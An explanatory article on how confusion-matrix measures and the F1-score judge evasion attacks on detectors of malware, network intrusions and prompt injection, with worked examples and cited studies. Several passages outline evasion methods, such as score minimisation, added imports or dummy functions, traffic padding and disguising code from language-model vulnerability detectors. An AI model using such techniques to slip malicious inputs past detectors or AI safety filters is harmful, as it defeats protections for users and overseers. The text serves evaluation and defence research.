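# Confusion-matrix measures and the F1-score as tests of whether an evasion attack on a binary classifier has succeeded

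## Evasion attacks, the confusion matrix and the F1-score

An evasion attack is an attempt to get a malicious input past an automated detector by changing the input rather than the detector. Spammers misspell the words that give spam away, or pad a message with words from legitimate mail. Malware authors rewrite a program so that it does the same damage but no longer looks like known malware. Researchers often use the F1-score, a measure from ordinary machine learning, to judge how well such an attack worked. It combines the share of malicious inputs that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Whether a large fall in F1 under attack means that the attack succeeded depends on which errors caused the fall.

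### Detectors, scores and thresholds

The detectors are binary classifiers, programs that assign every input to one of two classes, here malicious and benign. Most compute a score s(x) for the input x, where a higher score means a more suspicious input, and compare it with a threshold t. If s(x) > t, the label is "malicious"; otherwise it is "benign". *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) describes classification in general this way. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) uses the same scheme for security applications, with the threshold at zero.

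A malware detector scores a file, such as a Windows program or a PDF document, and a network intrusion detector scores traffic. Prompt-injection detectors, a newer kind, score text that a language model is about to process. A high score means the text probably contains instructions planted to hijack the model. The risk is greatest for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email or a web browser, because anyone may have written the text a tool returns. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) evaluates three released prompt-injection detectors, ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Prompt-Guard-2, and uses the probability each assigns to its attack class as the score.

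Evaluations differ in how they set the detector's threshold. *Confidently Wrong* sets it at the 99th percentile of benign inputs' scores. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), another evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, reports results at the default threshold of 0.5 and at a threshold chosen to flag 1% of benign inputs. The same detector can therefore give the same input different labels in different papers, so each error rate below applies to a detector at one particular threshold. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) even describes F1 at a fixed threshold as a measure of where the threshold is set rather than how well the detector works.

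### What the attacker changes

Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, give a compact definition. Write f(x) = 1 when the detector labels x malicious and f(x) = 0 when it labels x benign. The attacker starts from a malicious input with f(x) = 1 and looks for a change δ such that

$$f(x + \delta) = 0.$$

The change has to be small or careful enough that the malware still works and attracts no suspicion.

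Biggio and colleagues turn the search into an optimisation problem. Starting from a malicious sample x⁰, the attacker looks for the sample x* with the lowest score among those close enough to the original:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \, g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}.$$

Here g is the detector's score, d is a distance that represents the attacker's effort, and d_max is the limit on that distance. For spam, d might count the altered words, since a message with too many changes no longer works as an advertisement. The limits are stricter for PDF malware because the attacker can add content to the file but cannot feasibly remove any. An attacker who does not know g can train a substitute detector and minimise its score instead. A score just under the threshold is enough to evade detection, but Biggio and colleagues have the attacker seek the lowest score because the defender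 could stop an attack that barely crosses the threshold by moving the threshold slightly.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes evasion from poisoning by when the attack occurs. Evasion targets a trained model at the deployment stage, while poisoning corrupts the data from which the detector learns, so the damage is done before deployment. The taxonomy traces demonstrations of evasion against simple spam filters back to 2004.

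A standard test measures a detector on inputs drawn from the same source as its training data, and assumes that future inputs will come from that source too. An evasion attacker breaks this assumption by choosing inputs because the detector gets them wrong, so Biggio and colleagues consider classical performance evaluation unsuitable for judging security. Evaluators usually keep the classical measures but compute them twice, on the original inputs and on the attacked ones. This is a sensible fix as long as the measure responds to what the attacker is trying to achieve.

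### The four cells

All of these measures come from one small table, the confusion matrix, which sets the true class of each input against the label it received. The running example is a detector tested on 1,000 malicious and 9,000 benign inputs, before any attack:

| | Labelled malicious | Labelled benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Malicious inputs** | 900 true positives (TP) | 100 false negatives (FN) | 1,000 |
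| **Benign inputs** | 90 false positives (FP) | 8,910 true negatives (TN) | 9,000 |
| **Total** | 990 | 9,010 | 10,000 |

"Positive" refers to the class that the detector is meant to find, so a true positive is malware that the detector caught. A false negative is malware that it missed, and a false positive is a harmless program that it flagged. An evasion attack tries to move inputs from left to right along the top row, turning true positives into false negatives. Kozák and Jureček also study the opposite manipulation, in which someone alters a harmless program until the detector flags it. This moves inputs from right to left along the bottom row, turning true negatives into false positives. It harms legitimate software vendors, whose products the antivirus program then blocks, and reduces the public's trust in antivirus products.

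Four rates follow directly from the cells.

- **Recall**, also known as the detection rate or true-positive rate, is the share of malicious inputs that the detector catches: TP / (TP + FN) = 900 / 1,000 = 0.90.
- **The miss rate** is the remainder of that row: FN / (TP + FN) = 100 / 1,000 = 0.10, or one minus recall.
- **The false-alarm rate**, or false-positive rate, is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 90 / 9,000 = 0.01.
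- **Precision** is the share of alarms that are correct: TP / (TP + FP) = 900 / 990 = 0.909.

The false-alarm rate and precision are easy to confuse because both involve false alarms, but they have different denominators. This detector flags only 1% of benign inputs, but about 9% of its alarms are false because there are nine benign inputs for every malicious one. The false-alarm rate uses only the bottom row of the table, which counts the benign inputs. Precision uses the left-hand column, which includes both malicious and benign inputs, so a change to the malicious inputs alone can change it.

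The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}.$$

For the clean detector this is 1,800 / 1,990, or 0.905.

The F1-score uses the harmonic mean of precision and recall because a plain average can rate a useless detector too highly. A detector that labels everything malicious has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10, the share of malicious inputs in the test set. The plain average of the two is 0.55, while the harmonic mean is 0.18, because it stays close to the smaller of two very unequal numbers. *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets*, part of a 2008 textbook on document search, gives a more extreme example. If one document in 10,000 is relevant, a search engine that returns everything gets a plain average of 50% and a harmonic mean of 0.02%.

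This is a good reason to avoid the plain average, but not a reason to choose the harmonic mean in particular. Christen and colleagues note that the geometric mean penalises imbalance similarly, and they consider the choice between the two arbitrary. They also point out that precision estimates the probability that an alarm is correct and recall estimates the probability that a malicious input raises an alarm, but the harmonic mean of the two doesn't estimate any probability.

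### Where the F-measure came from

The score was not designed for security. It comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems, where the "positive" items are the documents relevant to a query. Christen and colleagues trace it to C. J. van Rijsbergen's book *Information Retrieval* of 1979. His chapter on the subject, *Evaluation*, describes researchers' dissatisfaction with having to judge a search system by a pair of numbers, and the mostly ad hoc attempts to merge the pair into one. Van Rijsbergen's own proposal was a measure of effectiveness,

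$$E = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha/P + (1-\alpha)/R},$$

where α sets the relative weight of precision and recall. With α = 1/2, E is simply one minus F1. Other weights give the wider family of F-measures, written Fβ, for a user who attaches β times as much importance to recall as to precision.

This quantity got the name "F-measure" later, apparently by mistake. Nancy Chinchor used the name in her 1992 proposal for scoring systems at the fourth Message Understanding Conference, a competition in extracting facts from text. Christen and colleagues repeat an anecdote that the organisers had taken it from a different function F in van Rijsbergen's book. In *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, Powers (2015) credits that conference series and TREC, a series of competitions in document retrieval, with popularising the score, and complains that publishing in retrieval or language processing without it had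 become virtually impossible.

F1 is appealing partly because its formula leaves out true negatives. This is an advantage in document search, where normally more than 99.9% of documents are irrelevant to a query and nobody wants to credit a system for not returning millions of them. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, does give that credit. In the running example accuracy is 0.981, but a detector that labelled every input benign, and so caught no malware, would still reach 0.90, while its F1 would be zero. Malware and injected prompts are also rare among the inputs that a working detector screens, so the habit of reporting F1 carried over from document search.

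F1 suits detection less well than it appears to. Powers observes that the number of true negatives can change arbitrarily without affecting F. Suppose the 90 false alarms in the example had come from 900 benign inputs instead of 9,000. The false-alarm rate would be 10% instead of 1%, which could decide whether the detector stays in use, but F1 would still be 0.905. Christen and colleagues conclude that the measure suits only problems in which the negative class is of no interest. In detection, the negative class usually matters. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) argues that a detector with acceptable overall scores may be unfit for use if it blocks too many legitimate prompts and interrupts people's work.

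F1 counts both false positives and false negatives but doesn't show how many of each a classifier makes. Christen and colleagues construct two classifiers for the same 1,000 objects. One has a precision of 0.942 and a recall of 0.650; the other has a precision of 0.654 and a recall of 0.933. Both have an F1 of 0.769. If the objects were files and the positives malware, the first classifier would let through 105 of 300 malicious files and the second only 20. Christen and colleagues advise against reporting F1 without precision and recall.

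### One attack, several readings

Suppose an attacker alters the malicious inputs in the running example, and 300 more of them get past the detector. The benign inputs and the threshold don't change.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| TP | 900 | 600 |
| FN | 100 | 400 |
| FP | 90 | 90 |
| TN | 8,910 | 8,910 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Miss rate | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.01 | 0.01 |
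| Precision | 0.909 | 0.870 |
| F1-score | 0.905 | 0.710 |

An attacker can judge success almost entirely from recall and the miss rate. Of 1,000 malicious inputs, 400 now get past the classifier, up from 100 before the attack. Precision and the false-alarm rate matter little to the attacker unless the attack is also meant to burden the defender with false alarms.

The defender needs the miss rate just as much, but cannot see it in daily operation because a missed input raises no alarm. The defender sees only the number of alarms, which has dropped from 990 to 690, and an analyst could mistake the attack for a fall in the number of malicious inputs. The false-alarm rate is unchanged, which confirms that the detector treats benign inputs as it did before. Precision has fallen from 0.909 to 0.870 because the same 90 false alarms now make up a larger share of a smaller total. A reader who saw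 only the precision might wrongly conclude that the detector had begun to flag more benign inputs.

The successful attack in this case lowered F1 by 0.195, from 0.905 to 0.710, but a rise in false alarms alone could produce the same drop. If the clean detector caught the same 900 malicious inputs as before but raised 635 false alarms instead of 90, its F1 would also be 0.710, although no additional malicious input had got through. An attacker who reported only the drop in F1 would therefore not have shown that the attack evaded anything, and a defender with only that figure would not know whether to look for intruders or for wrongly blocked mail.

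## Deciding what counts as a successful evasion

An evaluator can distinguish missed attacks from false alarms by writing a success criterion before running the attack. The criterion must specify what the attacker wants, whether an altered input must still do harm, what counts as one case, and how the system's outputs map to the labels "malicious" and "benign".

### The attacker's goal

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2017) classifies attacks on malware detectors by the security property they violate. An attack violates integrity if malware goes undetected, which adds false negatives to the confusion matrix. It violates availability if the detector labels benign samples as malware, which adds false positives. The paper treats evasion as an integrity violation only.

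Not everyone uses "integrity" and "availability" the same way. In a NIST presentation, Vassilev describes an integrity violation as causing incorrect model output, and an availability breakdown as disrupting timely and reliable access to the model. A false alarm is also an incorrect output, so on this wording an attack that provokes false alarms violates integrity too. It is safer to state in the success criterion which cell of the confusion matrix the attacker wants to increase.

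Many evaluations count any error as a success, a habit that comes from image recognition. *SAIPAS* (2025), which attacks systems that recognise objects in radar images, defines the "fooling rate" as the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong under attack, and traces the measure to a 2015 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues. An image classifier usually has no malicious class, so any wrong answer can reasonably count. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses the same definition for network attacks and calls the result "evasion success", so a harmless connection that the detector newly flags counts as a successful evasion.

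In the running example, the detector labels 9,810 inputs correctly before the attack. If an attack hides 300 malicious inputs, its success rate under the any-error criterion is 300 / 9,810, or 3.1%. An attack that instead makes the detector flag 300 benign inputs has the same success rate, although no more malicious inputs get through than before. False alarms can make up most of the total, because benign inputs are much more common. An attack that reversed 5% of the correct labels in each class would produce 45 new misses and about 446 new false alarms, so nine in ten of its "evasions" would be harmless inputs that the detector blocked. Standard attack algorithms can easily cause this, because in their usual form they push every input away from its correct label, including benign inputs towards "malicious".

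*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) reports one success rate over all traffic and another, "Evasion ASR", over attack traffic only. For attacks transferred from other models, the attack-only rate ranged from 0.39 to 0.78 across five datasets. The datasets ranked in the same order under both measures, so the broader criterion did not distort that comparison, but this could be checked only because the evaluators computed both. Even the attack-only rate can include traffic that the classifier mistakes for a different kind of attack, which would still raise an alarm.

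The simplest remedy is to alter only malicious inputs. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) does this for detectors that monitor traffic inside cars. The numbers of false positives and true negatives then cannot change, so the paper mainly reports recall.

### More than one benign label

Some detectors sort benign software into several categories, and an attacker may care which one an altered file lands in. In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) attacked a detector with one malware class and five benign ones: office tools, development tools, multimedia, security tools and administration tools. The detector examines the list of Windows functions that a program imports, and the attack only adds entries to this list. A separate model picks the benign category that each malware sample already most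 resembles, and the attack aims for that category.

Dautartas and colleagues separately report the share of malware that the detector no longer calls malware and the share that it assigns to the intended category. With 20 added imports, the figures were 70.05% and 69.61%, so more than 99% of the samples that escaped the malware label landed in the intended category. The choice of target probably explains part of this high share, because when the researchers added 20 imports at random, 84% of the samples not called malware still fell into the intended category. However, random additions hardly helped samples escape the malware label. The detector missed 12.8% of the malware, about the same share as with no additions.

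If a system lets all benign software run on the same terms, the attacker only needs to keep the malware from being labelled as malware. The benign category assigned to the malware matters when the system trusts some kinds of software more than others. Dautartas and colleagues suggest that malware disguised as a security tool might gain such extra trust, but say that this remains to be verified.

*NetGuise* (2026), which disguises network traffic from a censor's classifier, also distinguishes targeted from untargeted success. Its untargeted rate counts every flow (a sequence of packets from one connection) that the classifier assigns to the wrong class. If the censor blocks several classes, this rate could include flows that the censor still blocks because the classifier assigned them to another blocked class.

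### Whether the altered input still does harm

An attacker can get almost any malicious file past a detector by deleting the malicious part. The label "benign" is then correct, so nothing has evaded detection. The same applies to an injected prompt that gets past a detector but has become too garbled for the language model to follow.

*PhantomCall* (2026) measures whether altered malware keeps its original behaviour separately from whether the attack succeeds. The attack alters Windows malware by adding functions that run but do nothing useful, which changes the pattern of calls between functions that some detectors examine. The paper defines the attack success rate as the share of originally detected files for which the attack produces an equivalent version that the detector labels benign. It also defines a semantics preservation rate, the share of successful evasions that keep the original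 behaviour. This second rate would be 100% by definition if the success rate already excluded broken files, so the reported success rates seem to count every altered file that the detector labelled benign, even if its behaviour changed.

The researchers tested behaviour in a sandbox, an isolated environment for observing malware. They ran each original twice and its altered version once, and recorded the sequence of Windows functions that the program called in each run. They measured the difference between two runs as the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. Because malware does not behave identically every time, they compared the two runs of each original and set the limit at the 99.5th percentile of those differences. An altered file passes if it differs from its original by less than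 this limit.

Of the 1,706 evasions tested, 147 failed, and the pass rate ranged from 86% to 97% depending on the detector and its threshold. In 83 of the failures, the altered program made fewer than 20 calls, although the original had made at least 20 in both runs. For two of the three detectors, the most common cause of failure was that the malware relied on extra data at a fixed position in its own file, and the attack had moved that data by inserting a new section.

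The correction can be substantial. One detector, MalConv, reads a file's raw bytes. At the threshold that gives it a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the attack succeeded on all 559 files, but only 86% of the tested evasions kept their original behaviour. Multiplying the two rates lowers the share of working evasions from 100% to about 86%. That figure is uncertain because only 211 files made enough calls to be eligible for the test. The test is also lenient towards malware that normally behaves very consistently, because the same limit, based on the most variable originals, applies to every file.

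*NetGuise* normally counts an invalid flow as a failed evasion, so its success rate needs no such correction. A valid flow keeps the number, order and direction of its packets, adds only padding and delay, and stays within set limits on bandwidth and latency. Counting invalid flows as failures makes the success rate a better main measure, because it then includes only flows the attacker can use. Reporting the validity rate as well shows whether evasions failed because the detector caught the flows or because the attack made them invalid.

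Dautartas and colleagues argue that their attack preserves behaviour by design, because it leaves every original import in place. But they measured their main success rates on lists of imports and modified only ten real programs. *PhantomCall* is also designed to preserve behaviour, but 8.6% of the evasions tested still failed, so an argument from design is weaker evidence than a test.

### What counts as one case

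An evasion attack can have a high success rate per packet but a low one per session. Suppose a detector misses 40% of malicious packets, and an intrusion needs five such packets and is stopped if any of them is detected. If the misses are independent, the intrusion succeeds only 0.4⁵, or about 1%, of the time.

Repeated attempts raise the attacker's chance of success. If each altered version of a file has a 3% chance of passing and the attacker can send ten, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Similar versions tend to fail together, so the true figure would probably be lower, though still above 3%. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) therefore reports both the share of malware files that evade the detector and the average number of queries the attack needed to find a version that worked.

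Combining several attacks raises a similar issue. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) tests ways of disguising vulnerable code from language models that search for it. Its combined measure counts a piece of code as evading if any attack in the set changes the detector's answer. In the running example, three attacks that each got 150 of the 900 detected inputs past the detector could have a combined total from 150 to 450. This total suits an attacker who can find out which version passes, but the rate for a single attack is more relevant to an attacker with only one try.

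The unit also depends on how selective the attacker is. Demontis and colleagues distinguish targeted attacks, such as infecting a particular device with a particular piece of malware, from indiscriminate campaigns, in which the attacker doesn't care which sample gets through. A campaign that sends 1,000 malicious files and needs only one to get through can succeed against a detector that misses 0.1% of them.

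Many cases in a test set may also be copies of one another. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited the individual decisions of CASCADE, their own defence for language models that use external tools. Of the 5,000 texts in its test set, 3,281 consisted of another text placed inside one of five fixed templates. After grouping each text with its duplicates and templated copies, they found at most 1,286 independent cases. The templated copies were also easier to classify because the templates for malicious texts themselves contained signs of attack. Recall was 94.77% on the whole set but 85.84% on the distinct texts without templates.

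### From several outcomes to two labels

CASCADE has three possible outcomes: it allows a text, blocks it or refers it to a person for review. To calculate recall or a false-alarm rate, an evaluator must decide whether a referral counts as "malicious" or "benign". Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş did the calculation both ways for a single run, with these outcomes:

| Outcome | Malicious texts | Benign texts | Total |
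|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 28 | 23 | 51 |
| Referred for review | 3,269 | 155 | 3,424 |
| Allowed | 182 | 1,343 | 1,525 |
| **Total** | 3,479 | 1,521 | 5,000 |

If referrals count as "malicious", recall is (28 + 3,269) / 3,479, or 94.77%, and the false-alarm rate is (23 + 155) / 1,521, or 11.70%. If only blocked texts count, recall is 28 / 3,479, or 0.80%, and the false-alarm rate is 23 / 1,521, or 1.51%. The F1-score is 0.948 in the first case and 0.016 in the second.

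The figures differ so much because the system blocked almost nothing. According to its documentation, it combines several signals into a score, blocks a text at 0.49 or above, and refers it for review from 0.36. In this run the scoring rule blocked only 24 texts, all malicious and all among the first 48 requests. A calibration component sets the thresholds and uses different values during a warm-up period of 50 requests. Twelve of the texts blocked early appeared again later in the test, and the system then referred them for review. The result for a text therefore depended on its position in the test set.

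The other 27 blocks came from a filter designed to find leaked passwords and keys in the language model's responses. The test set contained no responses, so the system ran the filter on the first 100 characters of each input. It blocked four malicious texts and 23 benign ones, including a question about resetting a forgotten password. The false-alarm rate of 1.51% comes entirely from this filter, so it does not measure how well the scoring rule separates attacks from ordinary requests.

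The right count depends on what happens during review. If the system holds a text until a person approves it, and reviewers reliably recognise attacks, a referral stops the attack. If the text reaches the language model in the meantime, a referred attack is a miss. In both cases, the confusion matrix does not show the share of requests sent to reviewers, which was 68.5% in this run.

Counting referrals as "malicious" can also hide large differences between systems. In another run, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş had a local language model examine some of the referred texts, which turned 1,492 referrals into blocks. When only blocked texts counted as "malicious", recall rose from 0.80% to 42.28% and the false-alarm rate from 1.51% to 4.73%. When referrals counted too, the confusion matrix and the F1-score did not change.

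A similar choice arises when several detectors examine the same file. Dautartas and colleagues submitted their ten real malware files to VirusTotal, a service that checks a file with about 71 antivirus engines, before and after adding 50 imports. The average number of engines that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3. All ten attacks succeeded if success means that fewer engines flag the file, but none did if it means that no engine flags it, because at least 12 engines still flagged each one. For a computer protected by one antivirus product, only that product's result matters, and the average does not show it.

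Sometimes an attack has to pass two checks. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied a malware classifier that works alongside a drift detector, a second model that looks for software unlike the training data. An analyst examines the k most unusual samples (500 in most of the experiments) and blocks any malware among them. The attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the altered file benign and the file stays out of the analyst's queue. This criterion counts all malware sent to the analyst as detected, which assumes that the analyst recognises all of it.

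The second check can make a stronger attack less likely to succeed. On one collection of Windows malware, success against the classifier alone rose from 77.7% under the tightest limit on the attacker's changes to 100% under the loosest. Against the classifier combined with a drift detector called CADE, success could fall when changes that were already large became larger. CADE measures how far a sample lies from the centre of each known class. Large changes made the classifier more likely to label the malware benign, but they also made the malware unlike the benign software in the training data, so CADE was more likely to send it to the analyst. Biggio and colleagues' strategy of pushing the classifier's score as low as possible could therefore reduce success against such a system. The strategy works better against Transcendent, another drift detector in the study, which uses a sample's distance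 from the boundary between the classes and so can treat malware far on the benign side as typical.

### A criterion for the running example

Suppose the inputs in the running example are files, and the attacker wants to run malware on a protected computer. A success criterion could read:

The attacker aims to get malicious files labelled benign. An attack on a file succeeds if the detector labels the original malicious and the altered version benign, and the altered version still carries out the original's malicious behaviour in a sandbox. Both labels use a threshold set on clean data and left unchanged during the attack. A file that the system refers to an analyst counts as detected. Each original file counts once, and the attacker may submit one altered version of it. The evaluator separately reports benign files newly flagged as malicious and does not count them as successes.

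The attack in the running example turned 300 detected files into misses. If sandbox tests showed that 30 of these no longer worked, the attack would have 270 successes. The 100 malicious files that the detector had already missed would not count as successes, and neither would any new false alarms.

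## How the F1-score responds when an attack changes the errors

As the running example showed, F1 can fall when no additional malicious inputs get through. It can also stay the same or rise when the detector misses more malicious inputs than before, and it depends on which inputs the evaluator puts in the test set.

### Equal scores from different errors

Let M be the number of malicious inputs in the test set, since P already stands for precision. The detector either catches or misses each of them, so FN = M − TP, and the formula for F1 becomes

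$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN} = \frac{2TP}{M + TP + FP}.$$

As long as the test set stays the same, M is constant, so only TP and FP can change the score. An extra false alarm adds one to the denominator, which lowers F1 by 0.00045 in the running example. An extra miss subtracts two from the numerator and one from the denominator, which lowers F1 slightly more, by 0.00055.

The table shows the formula's results for the running example and for a noisier detector that catches the same 900 malicious inputs but raises 1,800 false alarms.

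| | TP | FN | FP | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, clean | 900 | 100 | 90 | 10% | 1.0% | 0.905 |
| 300 extra misses | 600 | 400 | 90 | 40% | 1.0% | 0.710 |
| 545 extra false alarms | 900 | 100 | 635 | 10% | 7.1% | 0.710 |
| 74 extra misses, 90 fewer false alarms | 826 | 174 | 0 | 17.4% | 0% | 0.905 |
| Noisy detector, clean | 900 | 100 | 1,800 | 10% | 20% | 0.486 |
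| Noisy detector, attacked | 700 | 300 | 450 | 30% | 5% | 0.651 |

The 300 extra misses and the 545 extra false alarms, which both give an F1 of 0.710, are two points on a line. Christen and colleagues show that classifiers tested on the same data share an F1 whenever FP = k · TP − M for the same constant k. Solving the formula above for FP gives the value of the constant:

$$k = \frac{2}{F_1} - 1.$$

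For an F1 of 0.710, k is about 1.817. The line runs from a detector with no misses and 817 false alarms to one with no false alarms and about 450 misses. From F1 alone, a reader can therefore tell only that the miss rate on this test set is between 0% and 45%.

### When F1 holds steady or rises

Some changes make every input look more benign to the detector. Suppose an evaluator appends the same paragraph of ordinary business prose to every message in a test set, both malicious and benign, and all the detector's scores fall. Some malicious messages drop below the threshold, as do some benign messages that used to cause false alarms. If the change removes all 90 false alarms and 74 detections, F1 is 1,652 / 1,826, or 0.905, the same as before, even though the miss rate has risen from 10% to 17.4%.

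The general condition takes a few lines of algebra. Let the attack remove d detections and r false alarms. The new score is

$$F_1' = \frac{2(TP - d)}{M + TP + FP - d - r}.$$

Cross-multiplying the old and new scores shows that F1 rises exactly when

$$TP\,(d + r) > d\,(M + TP + FP).$$

The definition of F1 makes (M + TP + FP) / TP equal to 2/F1, so dividing both sides by d · TP leaves

$$\frac{r}{d} > \frac{2}{F_1} - 1,$$

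where F1 is the score before the attack. In words, F1 rises if more than 2/F1 − 1 false alarms vanish for each detection lost. The right-hand side is the constant k again, because an attack that removes false alarms at exactly this rate moves the detector along its own equal-F1 line. The rule is exact for changes of any size.

For the clean detector in the running example, the break-even rate is 1.21 false alarms per detection, so removing 90 false alarms offsets the loss of 90 / 1.21 = 74.3 detections. F1 therefore rises very slightly if the detector loses 74 detections and falls slightly if it loses 75.

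The noisy detector starts with an F1 of 0.486, so its break-even rate is 3.11. The attack in the last row of the table removes 200 detections and 1,350 false alarms, or 6.75 false alarms per lost detection. This is above the break-even rate, so F1 rises to 0.651 even though the number of misses triples. The rise reflects a real improvement, since precision goes from 0.33 to 0.61 and analysts have 1,150 alarms to work through instead of 2,700. But an evaluator who used only F1 to judge whether the attack let more malware through would get the wrong answer.

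The break-even rate rises as F1 falls, from 1.22 at an F1 of 0.9 to 1.5 at 0.8 and 3 at 0.5. But a detector whose F1 is low because of false alarms also has many more of them to lose, so an attack can remove more of its detections without lowering F1. The maximum is FP / (2/F1 − 1), which is 74 for the detector in the running example and 578 for the noisy one. The noisy detector's recall could fall from 0.90 to 0.32 with no fall in F1 if the same perturbation removed every false alarm.

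All of this happens only if the benign results change. An attacker who alters only malicious files and sends them to an unchanged detector cannot remove any false alarms. The problem arises when an evaluator perturbs the whole test set, draws a new benign sample for the attacked run, or lets the threshold change between the two measurements. Raising the threshold has the same effect as the business prose, since it can only reduce the numbers of detections and false alarms.

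### What F1 gets right

Researchers who report F1 have a good reply to these examples, which is that a careful evasion test rules them out. If the test set, the threshold and the benign outcomes are all fixed, FP is a constant and TP is the only thing left that can vary. The slope of F1 with respect to TP is then

$$\frac{dF_1}{dTP} = \frac{2(M + FP)}{(M + TP + FP)^2},$$

which is always positive. Every extra miss lowers F1, so F1 ranks any set of attacks on the detector in exactly the same order as recall does. The automotive study mentioned earlier, which altered only the malicious messages, could have ranked its attacks on each detector by F1 without changing the order.

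Under the same conditions F1 even contains the same information as recall, provided that the evaluator also publishes M and FP. Rearranging the formula gives

$$TP = \frac{F_1\,(M + FP)}{2 - F_1}.$$

With an F1 of 0.710, 1,000 malicious inputs and 90 false alarms, this gives 600 detections, and so a recall of 0.60.

The guarantee holds only for comparing attacks on the same detector, because each detector has its own FP. Suppose a competing detector still catches 700 of the 1,000 malicious inputs under attack and raises 400 false alarms. Its F1 is 1,400 / 2,100, or 0.667. The detector in the running example catches only 600 but scores 0.710, so ranking the two by "robust F1" would favor the one that misses more malicious inputs.

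Even where the order is right, the size of the change can mislead. With no false alarms at all, precision is 1 and the formula reduces to

$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1 + R},$$

where R is recall. A detector that misses half of all malicious inputs still scores 0.667. The next table gives the score at several levels of recall, with no false alarms and with the 90 of the running example.

| Recall | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
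|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with no false alarms | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.857 | 0.667 | 0.400 | 0.182 |
| F1 with 90 false alarms | 0.957 | 0.905 | 0.815 | 0.629 | 0.373 | 0.168 |

F1 is less sensitive to changes in recall when recall is high, which is where detectors usually start. In the upper row, losing one percentage point of recall lowers F1 by only half a point when recall is near perfect, but by two points when it is near zero. So an attack that cuts recall from 1.00 to 0.75 lowers F1 by 0.143, while one that cuts it from 0.25 to 0.10 lowers F1 by 0.218, although the first lets through 25 more of every 100 malicious inputs and the second only 15 more. Anyone who compares the size of F1 drops across detectors will tend to underrate attacks on good detectors.

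A rescaled version of the score removes this distortion. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *F∗: An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure*, define

$$F^* = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}.$$

F* is a version of F1 designed to have a plain meaning. It is the share of inputs that are both malicious and flagged by the detector, out of all those that are either. Because F* always rises and falls with F1, it never changes a ranking. Its other advantage is that it is directly proportional to recall in a controlled evasion test, because TP + FP + FN equals M + FP, which doesn't change. In the running example, the attack cuts recall by a third, from 0.90 to 0.60, and F* also falls by a third, from 0.826 to 0.550, while F1 falls by only 21%. However, F* is no better than F1 for distinguishing the 300 extra misses from the 545 extra false alarms, since two detectors with equal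 F1 always have equal F*.

### The choice of positive class

F1 is calculated for one positive class, which so far has been "malicious". Powers warns that reversing the labels can give a very different score. With "benign" as the positive class, true negatives take the place of true positives, and the formula becomes 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN). In the running example TN is 8,910, so 300 extra misses lower the score only slightly, from 17,820 / 18,010 (0.989) to 17,820 / 18,310 (0.973).

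Averages over the two classes fall in between. The last column below shows the result if the attack gets all 1,000 malicious inputs past the detector.

| | Before the attack | 300 extra misses | Nothing detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, malicious positive | 0.905 | 0.710 | 0 |
| F1, benign positive | 0.989 | 0.973 | 0.942 |
| Macro F1 | 0.947 | 0.842 | 0.471 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.981 | 0.947 | 0.848 |
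| Micro F1 | 0.981 | 0.951 | 0.891 |

Many evaluators leave this choice to a setting in their software. In the *f1_score* function of scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, the binary setting reports only the score for the class that the user names as positive. The macro setting takes the plain mean of the two class scores. The weighted setting takes a mean weighted by each class's number of true members, which the documentation describes as accounting for label imbalance. This correction is usually wrong for a detector. Benign inputs make up nine tenths of the running example, so benign F1 gets nine tenths of the weight, and a detector that catches nothing still scores 0.848.

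Micro F1 pools the counts of both classes before calculating the score, which makes it equal to accuracy, as Opitz (2024) notes in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*.

Macro F1 conceals less, but the name is used for two formulas. One averages the F1-scores of the classes. The other averages precision and recall over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of those two averages. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) shows that the results can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently. In the running example, both formulas give 0.947 before the attack, but afterwards the first gives 0.842 and the second 0.850. The difference is small here, but a paper that used one formula for the clean score and the other for the attacked score would add an error unrelated to the attack.

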